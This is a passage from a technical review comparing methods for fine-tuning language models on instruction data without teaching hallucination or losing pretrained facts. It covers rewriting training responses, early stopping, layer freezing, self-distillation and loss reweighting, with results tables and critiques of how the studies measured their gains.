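A refusal can replace an answer that states one fact, but a long response usually mixes known and unknown facts, so replacing all of it would discard the known ones too. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead had the base model write the target responses for factual prompts.

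Their pilot experiment also tests the imitation argument. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The team then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 183 other people.

| Model | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% |
| Tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9% |
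| Tuned on biographies with documents | 35.7% |

The model trained on the more accurate text was less accurate, as one would expect if imitating a better-informed writer teaches a model to make things up. The gap of 2.2 points is small for a test of this size, but it became much larger when the team used preference training. Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies to the ones from memory lowered the supported share to 23.5%.

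The full method first sorts prompts by whether they need a factual answer. Lin and colleagues kept the human responses for prompts that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, the base model wrote ten responses, guided by human responses to five similar prompts.

With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 OpenAssistant examples, this raised the share of biography claims that were supported from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. An LLM judge found the model about as helpful as one trained on human responses alone.

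This method can fail because a model's own answer may not reflect what it knows. If the base model guesses, the guess enters the training data as a confident statement. Becker and colleagues found no benefit when they tried FLAME on Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model.

### Removing doubtful claims

Another approach keeps the human response but removes the parts the model seems uncertain about. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, point out that even LIMA contains such material. One of its responses cites a 2009 paper on glial cell migration in the brain, which a base model is unlikely to have memorized.

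GPT-4o splits each response into atomic claims, and the team scores each claim's uncertainty using the base model's probabilities. The team then drops the most uncertain quarter and has GPT-4o combine the rest into a new response.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and a set of long human answers full of specialised facts. When they increased the original training data from 10% to 100% of the set, the share of supported claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. After they removed the doubtful claims, adding data made the model more accurate. The models trained for only three epochs, so the harm did not require very long training. However, removing the doubtful claims made answers less helpful, according to an LLM judge told to ignore truthfulness.

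Wu and colleagues therefore proposed UNIT, which keeps the whole response and appends a list of the claims the model is unsure about. They scored the warnings by averaging the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left alone. Flagging at random gives 50%, and UNIT scored between 50% and 55%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty score reached only about 62%. The warnings would hardly help a reader find the errors, and the model would still have trained on every doubtful claim. In their comparison, Becker and colleagues used the version that removes the uncertain claims.

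### Asking the base model about each claim

Becker and colleagues tried to improve on both approaches. Their method, Evidence Rewrite, starts with the base model's own response, as FLAME does. The base model first expands this draft in a brainstorming step, because later checking shortens it. Unlike FLAME, the method then checks each claim against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini writes a new response from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little remains.

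Recall Rewrite starts with the human response and tests each claim in it as in the experiment on known shares. The base model answers five questions about the claim, each of them twice. In one OpenAssistant example, a user quotes a verse and asks which song it comes from and who wrote it. The response correctly names the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", written by John Lennon.

A teacher model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the claims from this response and sets aside any that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or logical steps. It writes the questions to make sense without the original conversation, then labels each of Qwen's ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

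| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Unrelated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verse comes from "Dear Prudence" | 0 | 10 | 0 | Remove |
| John Lennon wrote the words of "Dear Prudence" | 0 | 7 | 3 | Remove |
| "Dear Prudence" is a song by the Beatles | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keep |

A claim counts as known if it has supporting answers to at least two questions and contradicting answers to at most two. The minimum guards against a question that gives the answer away, while the maximum leaves room for badly worded questions. The rule also admits some facts that the model recalls only part of the time, which is desirable because such facts were useful in the PaLM experiments.

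Qwen attributed the verse to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers, so the first claim fails. The second fails too. The remaining claim doesn't answer the user's question, and GPT-5 mini replaces the response with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

Most changes are smaller. In the response about dark matter, the rewrite deletes only the sentence containing the 85% figure. In another response, it replaces the pound of vegetation a groundhog eats each day with "a modest amount". Across 3,467 responses, the procedure removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims and produced 302 refusals. Excluding refusals, the median rewritten response kept 97% of its characters.

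The procedure also makes mistakes. For example, it removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Every question asked for both the city and the year. Qwen gave the right year in nine answers out of ten but named the wrong city in answers to three questions, one more than the rule allows. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers. The procedure removed them because too few answers supported them, sometimes only because the questions were vague.

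Some refusals had nothing to do with missing knowledge. One user said they had eaten no food that day and asked whether they had eaten pizza. GPT-5 mini replaced the correct answer, "No", with a refusal, although none of the answer's claims had failed. The tuned model seems to have learned to do this too. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Those refusals account for all of the score it lost on the test.

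### The comparison on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on each version of the OpenAssistant data and tested the resulting models on the 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu subjects from their other experiments.

| Training responses | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
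| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 73.0% |
| Doubtful claims removed (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but it halved their number in the biographies. Removing doubtful claims deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The model trained this way made almost as many supported claims about people as the original and, going by the published shares, about a third fewer unsupported ones, without refusing more often. This method may be the better choice for a developer who wants informative answers.

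Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies also depends heavily on the refusals in its training data. In a separate experiment, the team used the same rule but kept only 100 of the refusal examples. The model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below that of the model trained with doubtful claims removed. On WildHalu, its supported share fell only to 82.8%.

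### Why counting refusals as correct overstates the gain

Recall Rewrite raised the paper's main factuality score, FActScore, from 34.1 to 76.4. This score averages the share of supported claims over all 500 biographies and counts each refusal as 100%, so a model that refused every request would score 100.

The contribution of the refusals is easy to remove. If $s$ is the average score on the 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model wrote, then

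$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248\,s}{500} = 76.4$$

and $s$ is 52.4. The same calculation for the original model gives 33.6, so the gain shrinks from 42 points to 19.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of Recall Rewrite, because the model declined to describe the people it knew least about. The fairest test uses only the 248 people whom both models described. For these people, the original model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The true share rose from about 49% to 56%. Of the 20-point rise in the table above, roughly 12 points came from declining to describe some people and 8 from more accurate answers about the rest.

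Recall Rewrite declined to describe 252 people, which was usually sensible. The original model wrote biographies of 248 of them. In 224 of these biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one of the 248 was mostly right. For example, the model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest.

Recall Rewrite's refusals were less well targeted on WildHalu. It declined 55 subjects, including eight that the original model had been at least 70% right about. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, which the original model had described in 21 claims, all true. Recall Rewrite can also still give badly wrong answers. Its answer about Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, described light blue wings and contained 15 false claims, compared with four in the original model's answer.

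UnknownBench mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. In the part where random nouns in real questions are replaced with invented concepts, the Recall Rewrite model refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for the original model. But a larger share of its refusals were of questions that had an answer (37%, compared with 32% for the original).

### Do later training stages achieve the same thing?

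An assistant usually goes through more training after SFT, which might make rewriting the training answers unnecessary. This can be checked with OLMo 3, because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They trained the model with SFT on Dolci, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and then with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can verify. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints and also trained the OLMo base model on OpenAssistant.

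| Model | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | WildHalu: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| OpenAssistant, original | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

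On biographies, the later stages raised both the share of claims that were supported and the number of refusals, much as Recall Rewrite did. Part of their gain must therefore also come from avoiding obscure people. But after DPO the model gave more supported claims in total, even though it declined to write about 191 more people. Recall Rewrite never produced such an increase. On WildHalu, the later stages made little difference, and Recall Rewrite did better with SFT alone.

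Becker and colleagues did not run preference or reward training on a Recall Rewrite model, so it is unknown whether combining the methods would give larger gains than either alone. FLAME offers some evidence from an older model. Lin and colleagues varied the SFT data and the preference data separately, and the table gives the share of biography claims that were supported for each combination.

| SFT data | Preferences for helpfulness only | Preferences for helpfulness and accuracy |
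|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 42.3% | 44.9% |
| Own answers for factual prompts | 46.3% | 47.9% |

Changing the SFT data alone added 4.0 points, and changing the preferences alone added 2.6. Doing both added 5.6, most of the 6.6 points that the separate gains sum to.

In the same experiments, preference training for helpfulness alone raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, because the judge favoured long, detailed answers. Preference training might therefore undo some of what Recall Rewrite achieves or, if it rewards caution, produce a model that refuses far too often.

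### Cost and the teacher model

Sorting facts by what a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated 170 answers for each one-fact question. Recall Rewrite needs ten per claim, but a typical OpenAssistant response contains 11 or 12 factual claims, so it needs about 115 answers per response.

Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 for GPT-5 mini to process their whole dataset, or about 1.3 cents per response. At that rate, the 939,344 examples in Tülu 3 would cost around $12,000. This leaves out the cost of running the base model, and longer responses would cost more.

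A developer also has to repeat part of the work for each new base model, because different models know different things. The claims and questions, which made up about two-thirds of the cost, can be reused. Becker and colleagues still think that large instruction datasets will need a cheaper way to test what a model knows.

The method's dependence on its teacher, GPT-5 mini, may be harder to fix than its price. GPT-5 mini chooses the claims, writes the questions, judges the answers and writes the new responses, so a fault in any step ends up in the training data. In one programming example, GPT-5 mini rewrote working code in a different style because a single claim about a Rust language feature had failed the test.

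Because GPT-5 mini was the only teacher, the main comparison can't fully separate the benefit of removing unknown claims from the effects of that model's writing and its tendency to refuse. The experiment that varied the share of known claims is more informative, because all three versions of its data went through the same teacher and had the same number of refusals. The model trained only on known claims was still the most accurate.

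## Can the training method limit the damage from unknown facts?

Rewriting demonstrations takes a lot of work, so a developer may prefer to keep them as they are and change how the model trains on them. A developer who only wants to teach the model an assistant's manner can try to keep it from learning the new facts. A company that wants the model to know its products has a harder task, because the model has to learn new facts without losing old ones.

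### Stopping before the model learns the new facts

Early stopping is the easiest way to keep a model from learning new facts, because models learn how to answer long before they learn the unknown facts. It avoided nearly all the harm from those facts in the PaLM experiments.

It is hard to choose when to stop training, because different measures reach their best values at different times. In one experiment in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), stopping based on the loss on unseen examples would have ended training after about two epochs, but an LLM judge rated the eight-epoch model as good or better. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tuned a small Qwen model on Alpaca data. The judge's preferences favored the fourth epoch, but accuracy on facts the model already knew had peaked at 86.9% after the third and dropped to 80.3% by the fourth.

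Choosing when to stop training is even harder with a mixture of tasks. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on ten datasets at once. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on a set of algebra problems and after 2.75 on a set of science questions, so any single stopping point overtrains the first or undertrains the second. Most developers still use the same number of epochs for all tasks, such as two for OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

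Their method, mSFT, trains on the whole mixture until some dataset passes its peak. It then returns to the checkpoint at that peak, drops the dataset and continues with the rest. Returning matters because dropping one dataset moved the best stopping points of the others by 0.91 epochs on average, so a developer can't find them all in a single trial run. Average accuracy over six models rose from 61.9% to 63.7%. The team used the same questions to choose each method's best checkpoint and to report its score, which somewhat inflates every method's score. It also measured only task accuracy, so nobody yet knows whether stopping each dataset separately protects old facts.

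### Freezing the layers that store facts

Kaplan and colleagues tried a more direct approach, freezing some of the network's weights during training. They used the same mixture of known and unknown facts as in their other experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Weights updated | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
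| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (gate and up matrices) | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (down matrix) | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93.1% and taught the model almost none of the unknown facts. The model also learned the task slightly less well, since its accuracy on the known training questions was about four points lower than with full training.

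The middle rows suggest that attention layers offer no special protection. Held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more new facts, whichever part of the network the team trained. Freezing seems to work because it makes facts hard to learn, so it is useless when a developer wants the model to learn them. A passage accompanying the paper's results for larger models describes training the whole attention block as insufficient, which contradicts the table above. Developers should therefore check the result on their own model.

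LoRA, a related option, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after instruction tuning on code, a model tuned with LoRA scored 0.509 on tests of its earlier abilities, versus 0.414 after full fine-tuning. In mathematics, training a high-rank adapter caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. The protection was weaker for facts. Kaplan and colleagues' best LoRA run learned the unknown facts as well as full training did, but kept held-out accuracy at only 83.4%.

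### Self-distillation

Self-distillation aims to let the new facts in. Kaplan and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of the model at that point.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities depart from the copy's.

The loss is

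$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $q_t(v)$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the current model's. The inner sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$ divides the raw scores before the conversion to probabilities, so a value below 1 makes the likeliest tokens count for more. The team used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

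A model can learn a new fact even when a penalty keeps it close to a copy that lacks the fact. In a simplified case with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, if the copy gives the new answer a probability of $q$, the combined loss for that token is lowest when the model gives it $(1+q)/2$. In the earlier example, the memory gave Greece a probability of 0.31 as the location of the invented city Bergadena. The loss is then lowest at about 0.66, which is enough for the model to answer Greece. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing the probability towards 1, and this extra push would also move the answers for cities with similar names.

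With this penalty, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy settled at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary SFT. Accuracy on facts that the small model only partly knew gained even more, ending at about 58% instead of 43%. The penalty did not improve accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model had produced only in random samples.

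Freezing the copy before any training made the model learn the new facts more slowly and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of all the settings tried, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged the model from learning the question format. Copies from later epochs gave less protection because they had already begun to forget.

### Why penalties on the weights did less

An older family of methods penalises changes to the weights themselves. Kaplan and colleagues tuned several of these and compared them at their best settings.

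| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects the weights that seem most important) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

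They explain this by interference between similar names. A penalty on the size of a weight update doesn't specifically discourage updates that disturb the answer about Milan. Self-distillation penalizes changes in the output scores, where the disturbance appears. Milan is never in the training data, but its internal representation resembles those of names that are, so keeping their outputs stable helps keep Milan's stable too.

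A further test supports this account. The team applied the penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, and forgetting stayed near 3 points. With 76 random tokens, forgetting was about 10 points, as with ordinary SFT. The protection therefore came from preserving the ranking of plausible answers.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to elastic weight consolidation, which needs data from the earlier training to estimate which weights are important. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts instead. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a similar weight penalty reduced the loss of earlier skills by about 4 points, and by more when the sample used to set the penalty was broader. That is close to the 4.6-point gain that Kaplan and colleagues measured for facts.

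### The test on Alpaca

Lists of isolated facts differ greatly from instruction data, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. The training did not require sorting known facts from unknown ones. They used a language model to find facts in the data and write test questions, then measured accuracy on 229 held-out facts that the base model knew well. They measured overall quality with AlpacaEval, counting ties as half a win.

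| Training | AlpacaEval, after epoch 4 | Held-out facts, after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies kept more facts than ordinary SFT, and self-distillation did so with no visible loss in quality. But the samples are small. Self-distillation kept 13 more of the 229 facts than ordinary SFT did. The AlpacaEval comparison used 200 prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the only judge. The same untuned model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in repeated runs, so the 1.8-point lead for self-distillation could easily be chance.

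Ordinary SFT also reached 86.9% after its third epoch, higher than either remedy at the end. A developer who tracked factual accuracy and stopped there would have lost nothing on this measure. Self-distillation mainly removed the need to find that epoch. It would be more useful where the model needs long training or nobody has built a set of facts to test it on.

### Teaching the facts first, in a separate adapter

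Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, approached the problem from the imitation argument. They supplied the missing facts before the model saw the demonstrations. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two LoRA adapters:

1. Break the demonstrations into single statements, paraphrase each several times, and train a "knowledge adapter" on them.
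2. Freeze that adapter and train a second, the "skill adapter", on the demonstrations.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the model with the skill adapter alone.

In the second step, the model already holds every fact it must write down, so it has no need to guess.

For long answers, Liu and colleagues trained only on invented people. They made several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same person. One might contain only the birth year of an invented Avery Linwood and another only the birthplace. The skill adapter then had to write a different biography for each knowledge adapter, which taught it to include only facts the model had learned.

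They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with real people, medical topics and a short-answer quiz called PopQA.

| Training | Biographies: claims correct | Biographies: claims per answer | Medical topics: claims correct | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Better-known subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Invented data, no knowledge adapter | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
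| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

In the two bottom rows, the invented data was very harmful when the model learned from it directly, but useful once an adapter supplied the facts. The imitation argument predicts this result, although interference from thousands of new biographies could also explain part of the damage.

Prereq-Tune's biographies were also shorter. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 correct claims per biography for both Prereq-Tune and ordinary SFT, but about 9 wrong claims for Prereq-Tune and 14 for ordinary SFT. So the Prereq-Tune model mostly made fewer false claims rather than recalling more true ones. When the team varied the length of the training answers, Prereq-Tune did better at every length. The gains on PopQA were much smaller.

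The skill adapter did not learn the invented facts. Without the knowledge adapter, the model answered 4.0% of the questions about invented training subjects correctly, compared with 58.0% after direct training and 3.9% for a model that had never seen them. Prereq-Tune as normally used therefore does not add facts. A developer could add them by leaving a knowledge adapter in place. With this setup, the model answered about 95% of questions correctly in a test on new invented people, but the results in the table did not use it.

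### Changing the loss on doubtful facts

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, kept a single training run and weakened the push towards doubtful claims. They split each response into claims and gave each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1 for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits the higher score. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} -\alpha_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

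where $p_t$ is the probability of the target token and $N$ is the number of tokens in factual claims. The extra term grows as the model becomes more confident. For most tokens $\alpha_t$ is zero. In a factual claim it equals the risk score, provided that the target token is the model's first choice and would still be so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. With a risk of 0.4 and a probability of 0.8, the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.61$, or 0.64, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

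Oddly, that condition exempts the riskiest claims from the penalty. At a risk of 1, the cut would reduce the token's probability to zero, so the token could not remain the first choice and the penalty would not apply.

Xu and colleagues tuned three base models on answers that DeepSeek-V3 had written to real users' prompts. The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. General abilities held up on average. But none of the factual tests measures whether the model became more accurate from memory, because one tests faithfulness to a supplied text and the other two are quizzes for which the team put five retrieved passages in the prompt. With Qwen3 4B, the factual average fluctuated by less than a point as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, with no clear trend.

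Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, from *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), scales the loss for a whole example instead. The base model answers each training question five times, and if a share $s$ of its answers is correct, the example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{5s + 1}{6}$$

A fact that the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6, so the model still trains on unknown facts, but they influence it less. When the model never gets a fact right, the target is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" token, so the surveyor's example would become "Hexham" plus that token.

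On general questions from the HaluEval dataset, the weighted Llama model with 3 billion parameters attached the token marking doubt to 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 50.2% for a version of R-Tuning that used the same token. When the weighted model attached the token, its answer was wrong 92.1% of the time, well above the error rate of about 70% across all its answers. Accuracy fell slightly, from 31.0% with ordinary SFT to 29.8%. Using the weights without the token raised average accuracy over three datasets from 38.0% to 39.2%, so the small loss came from the token. The study did not measure forgetting.

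### Mixing in unrelated text

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, studied facts that a model had memorised in earlier fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it got them all right, then trained it on a second dataset and tested it on the first set again. When the second dataset also consisted of new facts, average accuracy on the memorised TriviaQA answers fell to 39.8%. Replaying a tenth of the old facts only partly prevented this loss.

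They then added unrelated text to one or both rounds, using twice as much of it as the training data. The text was either random words or passages from a knowledge-rich pretraining collection.

| Text added in first round | Text added in second round | PopQA facts kept | TriviaQA facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Random words | None | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Pretraining text | None | 17.5% | 8.8% |
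| None | Random words | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| None | Pretraining text | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Random words | Pretraining text | 84.9% | 88.9% |

Using pretraining text in the second round of training greatly reduced forgetting, but using it in the first round made forgetting much worse. When the second dataset was mathematics, code or chat, pretraining text generally helped more in the first round. With Mistral 7B, which forgot less to begin with, the combined method slightly lowered the share of TriviaQA facts kept. A developer would have to test the method for each model and dataset.

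Chen and colleagues explain the effect by the directions of the gradients. If $g_A$ is the gradient of the loss on the old facts and $g_B$ is the gradient of the loss on the second dataset, one small training step on the second dataset changes the old loss by about $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The model forgets when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and added text can change the direction of $g_B$. This explanation is only an intuition, because a model that has memorised the old facts perfectly has almost no gradient on them at the start of the second round.

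Chen and colleagues also found that a penalty on output probabilities gave almost no protection and that a weight penalty did better, which conflicts with the results of Kaplan and colleagues. The choice of reference model may explain this, since the output penalty keeps the trained model close to it. Chen and colleagues describe it only as the "original" model. If that means the model before it memorised the facts, staying close to it could not preserve them.

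### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it protected or improved | Does the model learn the new facts? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A test set for old facts | Old facts | Few | Short questions, Alpaca |
| mSFT | A test set per dataset, repeated rollbacks | Task accuracy | Not measured | Ten question sets, six models |
| Attention-only training | Choice of layers | Old facts | Almost none | Short questions, Alpaca |
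| Self-distillation | A frozen copy running alongside | Old facts | Nearly all | Short questions, Alpaca |
| Prereq-Tune | Statements and paraphrases, two adapters | Accuracy of answers from memory | Not once the knowledge adapter is gone | Biographies, medical topics, quizzes |
| PRISM | Claims and risk scores for every response | Answers with passages supplied | Not measured | Chat data, three models |
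| Knowledge weighting | Five test answers per question | Knowing when to express doubt | Not measured separately | Short questions, two small models |
| Added text | Pretraining text, longer training | Facts from earlier fine-tuning | Yes | Memorised facts, two models |

Only the methods in the first, third and fourth rows directly address the loss of facts from pretraining. Self-distillation is the only one of those three that also teaches new facts well, but the evidence for it on ordinary instruction data comes from one small model. None of these studies combined it with rewritten responses, although the two should be compatible.

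### When to add facts another way

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, is usually the better choice for facts that change often, such as prices, or that a user will want to check against a source. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model forget anything. In the knowledge-weighting study, putting the source passage in the prompt raised a combined score for accuracy and well-placed doubt from 11.3 to 57.8 on HaluEval. No change to the training raised it nearly as much. However, the study always used the relevant passage, which a real search will sometimes fail to find.

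Continued pretraining suits a large body of connected material that the model has to draw on without looking it up, such as the literature of a medical specialty. A single question and answer presents a fact in only one form, and Chen and colleagues cite work showing that models can use a fact flexibly only if they have been trained on it in varied forms. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* also found that instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, though it measured general abilities, not individual facts. The earlier work by Xue and colleagues suggests continuing pretraining on documents about the unfamiliar subjects before fine-tuning. This costs more than SFT, and the new documents can also interfere with old facts, so it makes little sense for a few thousand stable facts that users will ask about predictably. Fine-tuning with self-distillation is cheaper for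 those.
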